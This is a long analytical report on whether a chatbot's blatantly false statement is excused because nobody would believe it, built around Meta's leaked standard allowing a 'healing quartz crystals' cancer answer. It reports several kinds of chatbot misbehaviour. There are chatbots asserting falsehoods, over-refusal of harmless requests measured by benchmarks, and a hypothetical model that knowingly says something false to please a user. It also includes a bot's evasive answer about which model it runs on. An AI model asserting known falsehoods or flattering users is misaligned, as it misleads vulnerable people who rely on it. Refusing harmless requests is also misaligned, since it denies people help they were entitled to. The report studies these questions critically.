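# Does Obvious Falsity Excuse an AI Model's False Statement?

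## The argument and the case that illustrates it

Much of the worry about false statements from AI chatbots concerns errors that look right, such as a slightly wrong dose or an invented court case, since even a careful reader can miss those. Other false statements are plainly wrong at a glance. The excuse, as this report uses the term, is the argument that a model's blatantly false statement is harmless, or at least blameless, because no reasonable user would believe it.

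A rule that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, wrote for its chatbots shows why the question matters. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters article by Jeff Horwitz (August 2025), describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to a companion Reuters report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

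In one example, the document's drafters thought it acceptable for a chatbot to tell someone that stage 4 colon cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, "is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". They called this "obviously incorrect information" but permitted it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

That reason depends on the rules, not on whether readers would be misled. The argument is that a chatbot may output anything the rules don't forbid, and no rule forbids inaccuracy as such, so an answer can't be rejected for being false. The drafters introduced the obviousness of the error with the words "even though", treating it as a point against the answer that was outweighed by the lack of a rule. They did not claim that nobody would believe in the crystals. By the same reasoning, they would have had to accept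 an error that no layman could detect, such as a wrong survival rate for chemotherapy.

Someone defending the result would therefore have to add the excuse, since Meta does not make it. The missing rule explains why a contractor who checked the crystal answer would let it through, but not why the company should do without such a rule. A defender could use the excuse to reply that banning falsehoods nobody believes would not protect anyone.

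A company might have other reasons for not requiring accuracy. Developers cannot fully prevent their models' mistakes, and contractors cannot check every claim, so perhaps no product could meet a flat requirement. That is a fair point about subtle errors, but it does little to justify allowing an answer that the drafters had already recognised as false and could have listed as unacceptable. The excuse of obvious falsity, by contrast, covers only blatant cases. Even if it succeeds completely, Meta's rule still needs another defence wherever a false answer is believable.

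Two neighbouring provisions make the crystal example odder. The standards barred chatbots from giving definitive healthcare advice in words such as "I recommend". Read literally, this let a chatbot report the crystals as the usual treatment but not recommend them, even though a patient who trusted the report would come away with much the same idea of what to do. The other provision allowed false content if the chatbot explicitly acknowledged that it was untrue. A chatbot could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, a claim the drafters called "verifiably false", if it added a disclaimer. The drafters' reason for allowing the crystal answer included no such condition. Meta was willing to tolerate that answer, though the drafters did note that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" output.

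### Meta's response, and what became of the rule

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children, and its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples and notes in question "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". In a longer version of the statement, which Fox News printed, Meta said that teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios" had written hundreds of examples and annotations that were separate from the policies.

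That defence does not fit the crystal example well. A company can disown a stray annotation that contradicts its policy, but the note about the crystals was based on the absence of a policy, so it had none to contradict. Meta also did not disown the note. Horwitz reported that the company had left in place the provisions that let bots give false information. Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised the other passages the agency had flagged, and the company declined to provide the updated document, as Global News reported.

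Ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 19 August. They said it was unclear whether the revisions covered violent and false content for children, and asked for the current policies. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Josh Hawley (2025), one of the ten, separately demanded every version of the standards by 19 September.

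The changes reporters then described were about minors. By the end of August, Meta had announced that its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). Business Insider later obtained revised guidelines for contractors. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* lists items from them about child sexual abuse and role play with minors, but none about accuracy.

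Meta's practice does seem to have moved. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a new model in April 2026, the company described working with over 1,000 physicians on training data that would make health answers more factual. Both Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and the later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* have sections on honesty and on hallucination, the term for a model's production of unfounded statements. A firm that enlists physicians to improve its model's answers presumably does not want the crystal answer. (Results may lag behind intentions: a journalist who tried the model's health features in its first week complained of "terrible advice", in an article that beSpacific's *Meta’s New AI Asked for My Raw Health Data* excerpts.)

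But better training data makes a false answer less likely, while a content standard determines whether a reviewer must reject one that appears. None of these steps explicitly requires accuracy, and the 2025 provision may or may not still be in force.

### Assertions, frames and readers

The crystal sentence counts as a false statement only if it is an *assertion*, meaning a statement that someone puts forward as true. The same words would assert nothing in a novel about a quack healer, or in a reply to a teacher who had asked for five absurd cancer cures to use in a lesson. Both cases have a *frame*, which is anything in the context that lets the reader tell that nobody is putting the statement forward as true. The most common frame is a request for fiction. Meta's example, as Reuters reported it, has no frame. A chatbot tells someone how doctors typically treat a disease, which is an assertion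 in form, whether or not a machine can really make one.

A *disclaimer* is a notice that output may be inaccurate or is untrue. It matters a great deal whether the notice applies to a whole product or to a single answer. Meta applies one to the whole product by opening chats with the text "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." It gives a similar warning on its help page about AI chats with businesses. The label that the standards required on the story about the British royal applied only to that answer.

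An answer-level label can work as a frame, because the reader learns from it that this particular story is untrue. A product-level notice cannot, because it covers true and false answers alike, and someone who has read it still can't tell which kind the crystal sentence is. The notice may also be out of view. In the chats of Thongbue Wongbandue, a stroke survivor who died after setting out to meet a chatbot he took for a real woman, it had scrolled off the screen after the first few messages. Courts have begun to rule on how much legal weight such notices carry.

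A statement has *obvious falsity* if a competent adult with ordinary knowledge would at once judge it false. Whether the falsity is obvious depends on the reader as well as the sentence. The crystal claim is obviously false to anyone who knows roughly how hospitals treat cancer. A child may not know that, and an adult who has trusted crystal healing for years may know it but discount it. When Meta's drafters wrote "obviously incorrect", they were describing how the claim looked to them, as people who write content standards for a technology company.

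A *vulnerable user* is one less able than most to recognise or resist a false statement, whether through age, illness, impairment, distress or lack of knowledge. Vulnerability can be lasting or temporary, so a company could not identify these users once and exclude them. A competent accountant may be vulnerable in the week of a diagnosis. Meta offered its chatbots to users aged 13 and older, including some who know little about medicine. The topic also attracts vulnerable users, since many people who ask how doctors treat stage 4 colon cancer probably have it, or have a husband or mother who does.

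The *reasonable person*, finally, comes from law. Courts measure conduct against what someone of ordinary care and judgement would have done. This standard is a norm rather than a statistical average, so a court could hold that a reasonable driver would have slowed down even if most drivers on the road were speeding. In the same way, "no reasonable user would believe this" can be true however many users believe it.

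### The excuse in four premises

With those terms fixed, the excuse runs as follows.

1. The statement is blatantly false.
2. No reasonable user believes it.
3. A statement that nobody believes harms nobody.
4. A harmless statement needs no prohibition.

Therefore the statement needs no prohibition.

The argument is invalid, though it looks valid on a quick reading. Premise 2 concerns reasonable users, while premise 3 concerns everybody, so the argument needs an extra premise to get from "no reasonable user" to "no user".

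A defender could close the gap by claiming that all users are reasonable in the relevant sense, but the population of users is very large and mixed, and a single user who believes the statement is enough to refute the claim. Alternatively, the defender could claim that unreasonable users do not count, because a company need not write its rules around people who will believe anything. Plenty of sensible people hold some version of that view, and much of ordinary life depends on it. However, it changes the conclusion. The defender now concedes that the statement may harm somebody and argues only that the company is not to blame. The excuse therefore comes in two strengths, "harmless" and "blameless", and a person who argues for one can easily end up defending the other.

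The premises are open to different objections, which call for different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 depends on whether ordinary readers see the falsity that a drafter sees. Researchers can test this by showing people plain falsehoods and counting how many recognise them. The step from "no reasonable user" to "no user" fails if vulnerable users exist in any number. The relevant evidence there is the *base rate*, the share of all users who are vulnerable in a given way, and the record of what has happened when people with impaired judgement were told falsehoods.

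Premise 3 assumes that a false claim can do harm only through belief, which makes it less obvious than it looks. *Uptake* is the process that leads from encountering a false claim to acting on it. It has two steps, believing the claim and then acting on it, and either can happen without the other. A desperate patient may try a remedy that he thinks is probably worthless. Many more people may believe a health claim and never act on it. A defender of the excuse can fairly cite them, since belief without action usually does no physical harm.

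Premise 4 faces a different kind of objection, which counting people could not answer. If asserting a falsehood is wrong in itself, a company can have good reason to forbid a statement even when it is harmless. Someone who holds this view can accept the first three premises and even the shift between them.

### Harm, wrong and liability

These disputes involve three questions that people often confuse: whether the statement is harmful, whether it is wrong to make or permit it, and whether anyone is legally liable for it. The answers can differ for the same statement. A lie that fools nobody may be wrong without doing harm. A careful company may publish an honest mistake that hurts someone, and its conduct might still deserve little moral blame.

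Liability also depends on facts that are irrelevant to the other two questions, such as the country and the contract. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more*, compared the UK and US terms of service for Meta's Muse agent and found that Meta would be liable for more of the agent's mistakes in the United Kingdom. A user in Leeds might therefore have a claim when a user in Ohio, harmed in the same way by the same answer, does not.

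Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling material is doing something different from one that produces the material itself. In her view, the ethical difference is already clear but the legal question remains unanswered. Meta's own rules fit poorly with that distinction. Meta publishes a list of the misinformation it removes from users' posts, beginning with a category headed "Physical Harm or Violence", but its 2025 standards for its own chatbots did not require them to be accurate.

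## The case that plainly false answers deceive no one

There are better arguments for the excuse than the one Meta wrote down. A falsehood deceives a reader only if he believes it, and a free society does not tailor its speech to its most gullible members. Adults ought to check what a fallible machine tells them. A company that forbids every error may also get a chatbot that answers almost nothing. All of this is at least partly right, but much of it does not apply to an answer like the one about crystals.

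### Blatant errors and subtle ones

A careful reader may believe a dose that is wrong by a factor of two and take it, but hardly anyone would believe advice to eat gravel. Readers who see such advice learn that the tool is unreliable and treat its next answer with more suspicion. They also tell other people, and the company hears about the error. On this view, a company with a limited budget for accuracy should spend it on preventing errors that look right.

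A well-known test of this argument came in May 2024, when Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and placed above search results. Users quickly noticed false ones, as Fortune (2024) reported. One suggested keeping cheese on a pizza by mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Another began, "Eating the right rocks can be good for you". Google also told people that elephants have two feet, according to GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up*.

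Both famous answers began as jokes. Information Age traced the glue answer to a Reddit comment more than ten years old, and the rocks answer to a 2021 article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, headlined "Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day". Google added in *AI Overviews*, its own account of the episode, that a maker of geological software had republished the rocks article on its website. Hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, so the system used the republished article.

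People widely mocked the answers, and Google called them "isolated examples" in a reply to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*. Google then made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and forum posts as sources. 9to5Google reported that the glue advice still reappeared when a developer searched for "how much glue to add to pizza", in an overview based on news articles about the original mistake. Google seems to have disabled that overview too.

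The one person known to have followed the advice to put glue in pizza is Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, who did it as a stunt for an article. Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* quotes her telling readers not to try it.

That is decent evidence for the excuse, though weaker than it looks. The people who posted the answers had seen through them, and anyone who had followed one would have had little reason to say so. Google said that practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so that answer had little chance to deceive anyone. It also said that some other odd searches seemed aimed at producing errors. Many of the screenshots were fake. Patients and their families, by contrast, do ask about cancer treatment, and they may ask in a private chat, where no stranger will see a false answer and warn them.

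The argument that subtle errors deceive more people than obvious ones holds up better. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an AI Overview had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Stuff (2026), experts told the paper that this was the exact opposite of the right advice and might increase patients' risk of dying. Most laymen could not see that, since cutting down on fat sounds like something a doctor would say. Google disputed the findings, according to Search Engine Journal, saying that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the answers linked to reputable sources. In research on vaccine posts on Facebook, misleading but accurate stories likewise did more damage than outright falsehoods.

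Some errors are obvious only to some people. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* mentions a reported suggestion to clean a washing machine with chlorine gas. A chemist would find that as absurd as putting glue on pizza, but many other people would not.

So the argument shows that a blatant error is usually safer than a subtle one. This helps a company decide which errors to look for first, but it is no reason to keep an error that its staff have already found. Someone also still has to correct blatant errors. Google acted on the complaints about the glue answer because it regarded the answer as a mistake. Under a standard like Meta's, its staff could have received the same complaints and found nothing to correct.

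### Speech and its most credulous hearer

American courts have considered in detail whether speech may be restricted to protect the person most likely to be harmed or misled by it, because governments and plaintiffs have often sought such restrictions. The U.S. Supreme Court took up this question in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), although the case concerned obscenity rather than falsehood. Michigan had made it a crime to sell anyone, even an adult, a book whose language tended to corrupt the young. A trial court fined Butler $100 for selling one to a police officer. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that keeping such books from adults in order to protect children was "to burn the house to roast the pig", because it left adults "reading only what is fit for children".

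The ruling is narrower than those phrases suggest. Michigan already had a separate law against selling such books to minors, and Frankfurter did not object to it. He complained that the general ban reached far beyond the problem it was supposed to solve.

*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Hustler told readers in small print at the foot of the page not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public figure in Falwell's position must show that the publisher knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of fact, because free debate needs "breathing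 space".

People who cite Hustler Magazine v. Falwell to excuse plainly false answers tend to leave out that the opinion also calls false statements of fact "particularly valueless". The Court was protecting an ad that caricatured Jerry Falwell. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, noted that the jury had found "no assertion of fact" in the ad.

Falwell's lawyers did not have to show that anyone had believed the ad, but in *New Times v. Isaacks* some people had believed the satire. A Texas judge had ordered the detention of a 13-year-old boy over a Halloween story he wrote for homework. The Dallas Observer, an alternative weekly, responded with an invented news report about authorities jailing a six-year-old girl for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the article, they put her in ankle shackles after reviewing a disciplinary record that included "sitting on her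 feet". The paper ran the piece under the heading "News", without labeling it as satire, and made up quotations from the real judge and district attorney, who both sued. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, several readers, a radio host and a university newspaper took the story as true.

The Supreme Court of Texas, in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), ruled for the newspaper. It accepted that satire will inevitably mislead some actual readers but held that their confusion does not decide the case. The test is whether a hypothetical reasonable reader, who "is no dullard", could take the piece as fact after reading all of it. In a footnote, the judges gave examples of people fooled by The Onion. A Beijing newspaper had reported that Congress was threatening to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof, and a Michigan sheriff's department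 had issued an urgent warning about telemarketing by al-Qaida. The judges wrote that intelligent, well-read people "act unreasonably from time to time".

Courts handle hyperbole in much the same way. In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a newspaper's report that people at a council meeting had called a man's negotiating position "blackmail". It held that even the most careless reader would recognise the word as an insult rather than a criminal charge. The Supreme Court of Texas later relied on that decision.

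Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that looked like the official page of the police in Parma, Ohio. One post advertised an event at which paedophiles would receive honorary police commissions. Nearly a dozen people called the station, some unsure whether the page was real. The police arrested Novak, and he spent four days in jail. He sued after a jury acquitted him, and in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2019) the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let part of his case continue. Judge Amul Thapar wrote that the law uses a reasonable reader standard, not a "most gullible person on Facebook" standard, and that even a hundred confused people would not settle whether the page was a parody.

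Novak then lost in the Sixth Circuit's *Novak v. City of Parma, Ohio* (2022). The judges noted that he had deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake, and had reposted the department's warning word for word. They thought the officers could reasonably have believed those acts were unprotected, since nobody has a right to impersonate the police, and they gave the officers immunity from his claims. They also observed that a fake tax-office website could cause mayhem.

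The Onion then filed a friend-of-the-court brief in October 2022, partly a parody of legal writing, asking the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that parody works by imitating the real thing closely enough to fool the reader for a moment, that a label at the top would spoil the joke, and that a reasonable reader does not need one. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *Novak v. City of Parma, Ohio*, so it never ruled on that argument.

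These decisions make a strong case that a confused minority should not be able to suppress a joke. But they concern when the state may punish a speaker or make him pay damages. A company that tells its own chatbot not to describe quartz as a cancer treatment isn't punishing anyone or banning a book. A defender of the excuse can still borrow the principle behind *Butler*, that most people should not be denied something to protect a few, but he then has to explain what most people would lose if the chatbot didn't make such statements.

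Libel cases also differ in who is injured. The person who sues is the subject of the satire, not a reader who believed it. The Texas judge's reputation was at stake, while readers who believed the story about the six-year-old prisoner were embarrassed at most. A court can disregard some gullible readers in such a case because it is asking about someone else's injury. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, where a radio host sued over ChatGPT's output, a Georgia court asked how a reasonable reader would understand it. With the crystal answer, the gullible reader is the patient, and other readers' disbelief does not protect him if he acts on it.

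### Who should do the checking

Most people have heard that chatbots make mistakes. Meta warns users of this at the top of its chats, and Google's overviews include links for further reading. Adults already use other sources that they know can be wrong, such as weather forecasts, guidebooks and advice from relatives, and they would resent a rule that assumed they couldn't. Each user also knows better than any company how much depends on the answer. An obvious falsehood takes almost no effort to check, because ordinary knowledge is enough.

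The argument runs into difficulty at its last point, which looks like its strongest. Checking would only help a reader who doesn't see at once that the crystal answer is nonsense. But people check a statement when something about it makes them doubtful, so this reader has no particular reason to check. The general warning applies equally to every answer and gives him no reason to single this one out. He could look up everything the chatbot tells him, but then he would have little need for it.

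Checking can also fail. A patient who doubted a chatbot's answer might turn to Google, but for a while in 2024 Google's own summary might have told him that eating rocks had benefits. Companies also don't always encourage doubt. In its account of these errors, Google wrote that people trust its search engine to provide accurate information and that accuracy in Search is "paramount". A company that invites this trust is in an awkward position if it then blames people for believing its answers.

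A user's share of the responsibility also does not automatically reduce the company's. A pedestrian who crosses without looking is careless, and so is a driver who sees him and doesn't brake. Much depends on what each party knew. If nobody at the company has noticed a chatbot's error, it is reasonable to expect the user to share the job of catching it. But Meta's drafters already knew the crystal answer was false, and by leaving it as acceptable, they left a person with cancer, or a relative, to find that out again.

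The argument from adult responsibility has some force when the user is an expert, such as a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations without looking them up. Such a user deserves part of the blame, but the false answer may still have done harm.

### The cost of a strict rule

A company that penalizes its model for every false statement encourages it to refuse questions or bury its answers in warnings. This mostly harms people who would have used a straight answer sensibly.

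Over-refusal, a model's rejection of harmless requests, is a familiar problem. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, running with its standard instructions, refused 38 per cent of them outright. Justin Cui and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, tested more than two dozen models on a much larger set and found that those that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones.

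Later models refuse harmless requests much less often. In the system card, or report, released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic reported that each model refused less than 0.5% of harmless requests. The company used its own test, which is probably easier than one designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

However, these tests all measure caution about danger, and a rule about accuracy would produce a different kind of caution. OpenAI published a more relevant comparison in September 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. Its o4-mini model attempted nearly all of them, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong.

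The second model left more than half of the questions unanswered, as a defender of the excuse can fairly point out, but it gave only two percentage points fewer correct answers than the first. Nearly all the answers it withheld would therefore have been wrong. Withholding answers might look worse on everyday questions, where a cautious model could withhold more correct ones.

Google has accepted this kind of drawback. After the glue episode, it stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not proved helpful, and in January 2026 it switched them off for certain medical questions, as Stuff reported. Some people who would have read a correct summary now have to click a link instead.

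So the argument is sound against a rule that forbids every falsehood. Such a rule has a large downside because models and reviewers often cannot tell whether a statement is true, and they are overly cautious when they are unsure. But the argument assumes that a competent adult would see at once that a plainly false answer is false. If so, a contractor whose job is to grade the answer would see it too, and a rule against only plain falsehoods mostly avoids the problem.

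Software may need more help than a contractor does to recognize a joke. Pixel Envy described the jokes behind Google's answers as "obvious to us", implying that they were not obvious to a computer, and Google had to build better detection for satire and nonsense. Solving this engineering problem does not require a model to hedge about anything else. Nor does a model have to refuse the question if the crystal answer is banned. It can say that doctors usually treat stage 4 colon cancer with chemotherapy, often with targeted drugs and sometimes surgery.

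### What a reader would lose

The courts in the parody cases were protecting something that readers wanted. A reader who finished the Dallas Observer article had enjoyed a joke and taken in a criticism of two public officials, and the paper used falsehoods to deliver both. People who ask a chatbot for fiction or made-up examples also want the falsehoods they get. A user who reads that a suitcase "weighs a ton" gets a livelier sentence without being misled about the suitcase's weight.

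None of these people would lose anything if a model stopped sincerely asserting plain falsehoods in answer to real questions. Either their requests make clear that the answer is not meant as a sincere claim, or the words are plainly a figure of speech. Someone curious about crystal healing would not lose anything either, because the model could still say that "some healers claim that quartz can treat cancer," which is a true report about healers.

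A defender might reply that absurdity itself signals that a statement isn't meant seriously. The Supreme Court of Texas reasoned roughly this way when it said that improbable details showed a reasonable reader that the writer was joking. But that inference requires a writer who might be joking, in a publication known for it. A reader who finds an absurd line in a chatbot's answer about cancer would naturally conclude that the machine has made a mistake, and he has in fact been given a wrong answer rather than a joke.

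The rocks article went through this change. The Onion published it as satire, which American law would protect however many people it fooled. Google's system presented the same advice as an answer to a search, without the headline, the newspaper's name, the deadpan style or anything that had made the falsehood worth reading.

It is hard to find a reader who would be worse off without such answers. The answer about crystals could comfort a dying man only if he believed it, and the excuse assumes that nobody does. For the same reason, a defender cannot say that such answers inform or persuade anyone. He can say that they amuse people, as the glue pizza answer did, but people who want amusing falsehoods can ask for them.

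A better objection is that absurd statements sometimes turn out to be right. In 1784 Benjamin Franklin joked that Parisians could save on candles if the city woke them at sunrise with church bells and cannon, and the Sixth Circuit pointed out that daylight saving time arrived about a century and a half later. A reviewer who rejected whatever sounded ridiculous would sometimes reject a truth. That risk is a reason to judge answers by the evidence rather than by how silly they sound, and to let a model describe an unorthodox theory as unorthodox. It does not apply to the crystal answer, because anyone can check a claim about what doctors typically do against ordinary medical practice.

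The most serious loss from removing blatant errors is that users see fewer signs that the product makes mistakes. If a company removed the answers about crystals and glue but left the wrong doses in place, some users would trust the product more than they should. A company that cleans up its obvious errors ought to work on the subtle ones as well, or at least tell people how common they are. But the crystal answer is a poor warning, because it alerts only the readers who recognise the mistake and leaves the rest with a false account of how doctors treat the disease.

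## The objection that a false assertion is wrong even if nobody believes it

Some people would object to the crystal answer even if nobody ever believed it. On their view, honesty concerns what a speaker asserts, so a speaker does wrong as soon as he presents as true something he knows is false.

Philosophers have tested this idea on *bald-faced lies*, which a speaker tells although he and his hearer both know that they are false.

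### Lies that fool nobody

The traditional definition of lying requires an intention to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* includes a version by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive the hearer about its content.

In 2006 Thomas Carson described a student who has cheated in an exam. The student knows that the dean knows he is guilty, but she never punishes a student who doesn't confess, so he tells her that he did not cheat. A year later Roy Sorensen described a real case from Saddam Hussein's Iraq, in which a government minder named Takhlef assured the journalist Åsne Seierstad that everything the president had done was good, and that everything he did in future would be good too. Takhlef knew that she knew he was lying.

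Under Williams's definition, the student has not lied. He asserts something he believes is false, but he doesn't intend the dean to believe it, because he knows she won't. Carson's definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Instead, a person lies if he makes a false statement that he doesn't believe while giving his word that it is true. The student has lied under this definition, because he does give his word. A denial without that guarantee would not protect him. Jokes told on stage don't count as lies, because the comedian doesn't give anyone his word that they are true.

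The dean knows the same facts in both analyses. The obvious falsehood deceives no one but, if Carson is right, it is still a lie. A defender of the excuse therefore can't conclude that nobody lied just because nobody would believe the statement.

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey argued against separating lying from deception, which she called "an unhappy divorce". If lies need not deceive, she argued, we lose the obvious explanation of why lying is wrong. She proposed a broader sense of deception that includes concealing information, so that the student deceives the dean by withholding his confession. Don Fallis (2015) replied that bald-faced lies are not deceptive in any plausible sense. The dean already knows what the student did, so it is hard to see what the student is concealing.

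Other defenders of the traditional definition suggest that the liar means to deceive somebody else. Perhaps the student is trying to deceive the college, whose records will show no confession, and Takhlef is trying to deceive the secret police. Some deny that such statements are assertions, and therefore that they are lies. Daniel Harris, in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, argues that some of them are irrational attempts to deceive, made by people who have no real chance of succeeding. He was answering Andreas Stokke, who counts bald-faced lies as real lies and concludes that an assertion need not aim at being believed.

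Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. According to *Bald-Faced Lies*, a handbook chapter that reviews the experiments, ordinary speakers often think such statements are both lies and deceptive. But when the liar gives himself away by blushing, most people judge that he lied without intending to deceive.

### How wrong such a lie is

Sorensen thought that bald-faced lies are genuine lies, but his view still supports the excuse. He thought they lack what makes ordinary lies wrong. Since they fool nobody, he saw them as no more of a threat to truth-telling than sarcasm.

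There is a lot to be said for this. Hardly anyone would blame Takhlef, who could not safely have said anything else, and Seierstad lost nothing by hearing him. The student behaved badly, but mainly by cheating and then using the dean's leniency to avoid the penalty. When a politician denies something the whole country has watched on film, people resent the contempt it shows. In each case, how wrong the act is depends mostly on the circumstances. Without them, asserting a falsehood seems a fairly slight offence, and an oncologist who read the crystal answer would have little to complain about.

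So if the crystal answer were a bald-faced lie, this objection would give a company only a weak reason to ban it. But a bald-faced lie requires shared knowledge, as when the dean and the student each know what the other knows. Meta's drafters knew that doctors don't treat colon cancer with quartz, but they knew nothing about the person who would ask. Most readers would know the answer was false, but neither the drafters nor the chatbot could tell whether a particular reader was one of them.

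Sorensen's lenient view applies to speakers who know that their hearer isn't fooled, but not to those who merely expect it. A local who tells a tourist that the airport bus leaves from the roof of the town hall is probably joking. But if he says it with a straight face and walks away, he leaves the tourist to work that out, and some tourists will believe him.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

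All of this assumes that a chatbot can make assertions, which may not be true. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They require sanctions because they see assertion as a social practice with rules. People who assert falsehoods can expect blame and a loss of credibility, which gives listeners a reason to trust what others assert.

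On this account, a language model trained only to continue text does not assert, because its outputs don't have the function of describing anything. Further training for correctness may give them that function. Butlin and Viebahn still think that such a model does not fully assert, because its users cannot sanction it. If they are right, the crystal answer is not a false assertion by the chatbot, and the objection does not seem to apply to it.

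People who think that models do assert can point to how models' answers function. A user asks a question, gets a declarative sentence, relies on it and complains if it is wrong. The developer may then retrain the model, which somewhat resembles a sanction, though it is doubtful that a model has anything to lose. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have become common since the journal accepted the paper in April 2024, and a user who tells one that it misled him may change how it answers him next week.

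The objection can stand even if this question is left open. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss *proxy assertions*, which a person makes through an AI system. If a shop uses a chatbot to tell customers its opening hours, the shop has told them. It is less clear that Meta asserts every sentence its general-purpose chatbots produce, since no employee has seen most of them. But its staff had seen the crystal sentence, judged it false and marked it acceptable. Meta's position is close to that of an employer who tells his sales staff they may say something he knows is untrue. He hasn't said it himself, but he could hardly claim that nobody in the firm asserted it.

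### Lying and getting it wrong

Every definition of lying discussed above also requires the speaker to disbelieve what he says. A chatbot could produce the crystal sentence in at least two ways. In the first, its training data or a web page has led it to treat quartz as a real treatment, and it has made an error. Its statement resembles a lie only in the second, where it represents the sentence as false but produces it anyway, perhaps because the user seemed keen on crystals and training had rewarded agreement.

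A rough way to tell them apart is to ask the same model the question in a neutral form. If it then describes chemotherapy correctly, lack of information does not explain the crystal answer. The test is imperfect because models sometimes give inconsistent answers by chance, and because philosophers disagree about whether a model believes anything.

Obvious falsity counts against the model here because it makes an honest mistake less likely. A slightly wrong dose is probably an honest mistake, if a machine can make one. But a model that can explain how chemotherapy works presumably also contains the information that hospitals don't use quartz, so ignorance is a poor explanation of the crystal answer. Absurd answers can still be mistakes, though. Google's system recommended glue on pizza because it treated a joke as a recipe.

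The ban on lying in the OpenAI (2025) Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers "intentionally untrue statements", not honest errors. That version also listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 version merges these two into a single category of failures that originate with the model. He would have kept them separate, with good reason, because correcting an error takes better information, while correcting a lie requires changing what the model is trying to do.

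### What two developers require

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. An assertion is performative when both speaker and audience know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views, as with a character's line in a role play or a persuasive essay a user requested. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, but holds those to a higher standard than most people hold themselves to, ruling out even white lies such as claiming to like a disappointing present.

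The definition of a performative assertion, read literally, would cover Carson's student, since he and the dean both know that his denial doesn't express his real view. Sorensen might be content with that. But the definition does not cover the crystal answer, because a reader would take it for a mistake rather than a performance.

OpenAI starts from a similar position. In the 2025 text, it tells its models that by default they should not mislead people, whether by making false statements or by withholding something important. It also rules out white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI marks it as a violation to reply that she surely will if he is truly sorry. That reply is kind and might do no harm, but the model has no basis for it.

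The same text makes one small concession to the excuse by letting a model answer "how are you?" naturally when this is unlikely to make the user think it is human. OpenAI thus accepts that an untrue pleasantry is harmless if it confuses nobody. For factual questions, however, it asks for evidence-based answers that favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. Its example is whether the Earth is flat, and it makes no exception for that question, even though a wrong answer would fool hardly any readers.

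OpenAI and Anthropic differ over who may override the honesty rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. That instruction may come from a developer, a business that builds a product on the model, and the user may never see it. In one case in the 2025 Model Spec, a developer wants to hide that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks Fred about this, OpenAI approves of it replying that it isn't sure. OpenAI does warn developers that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, but the user who asked Fred had no way of knowing that the answer wasn't sincere. Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name and decline to say which model it uses, but Claude may not actively deny being Claude.

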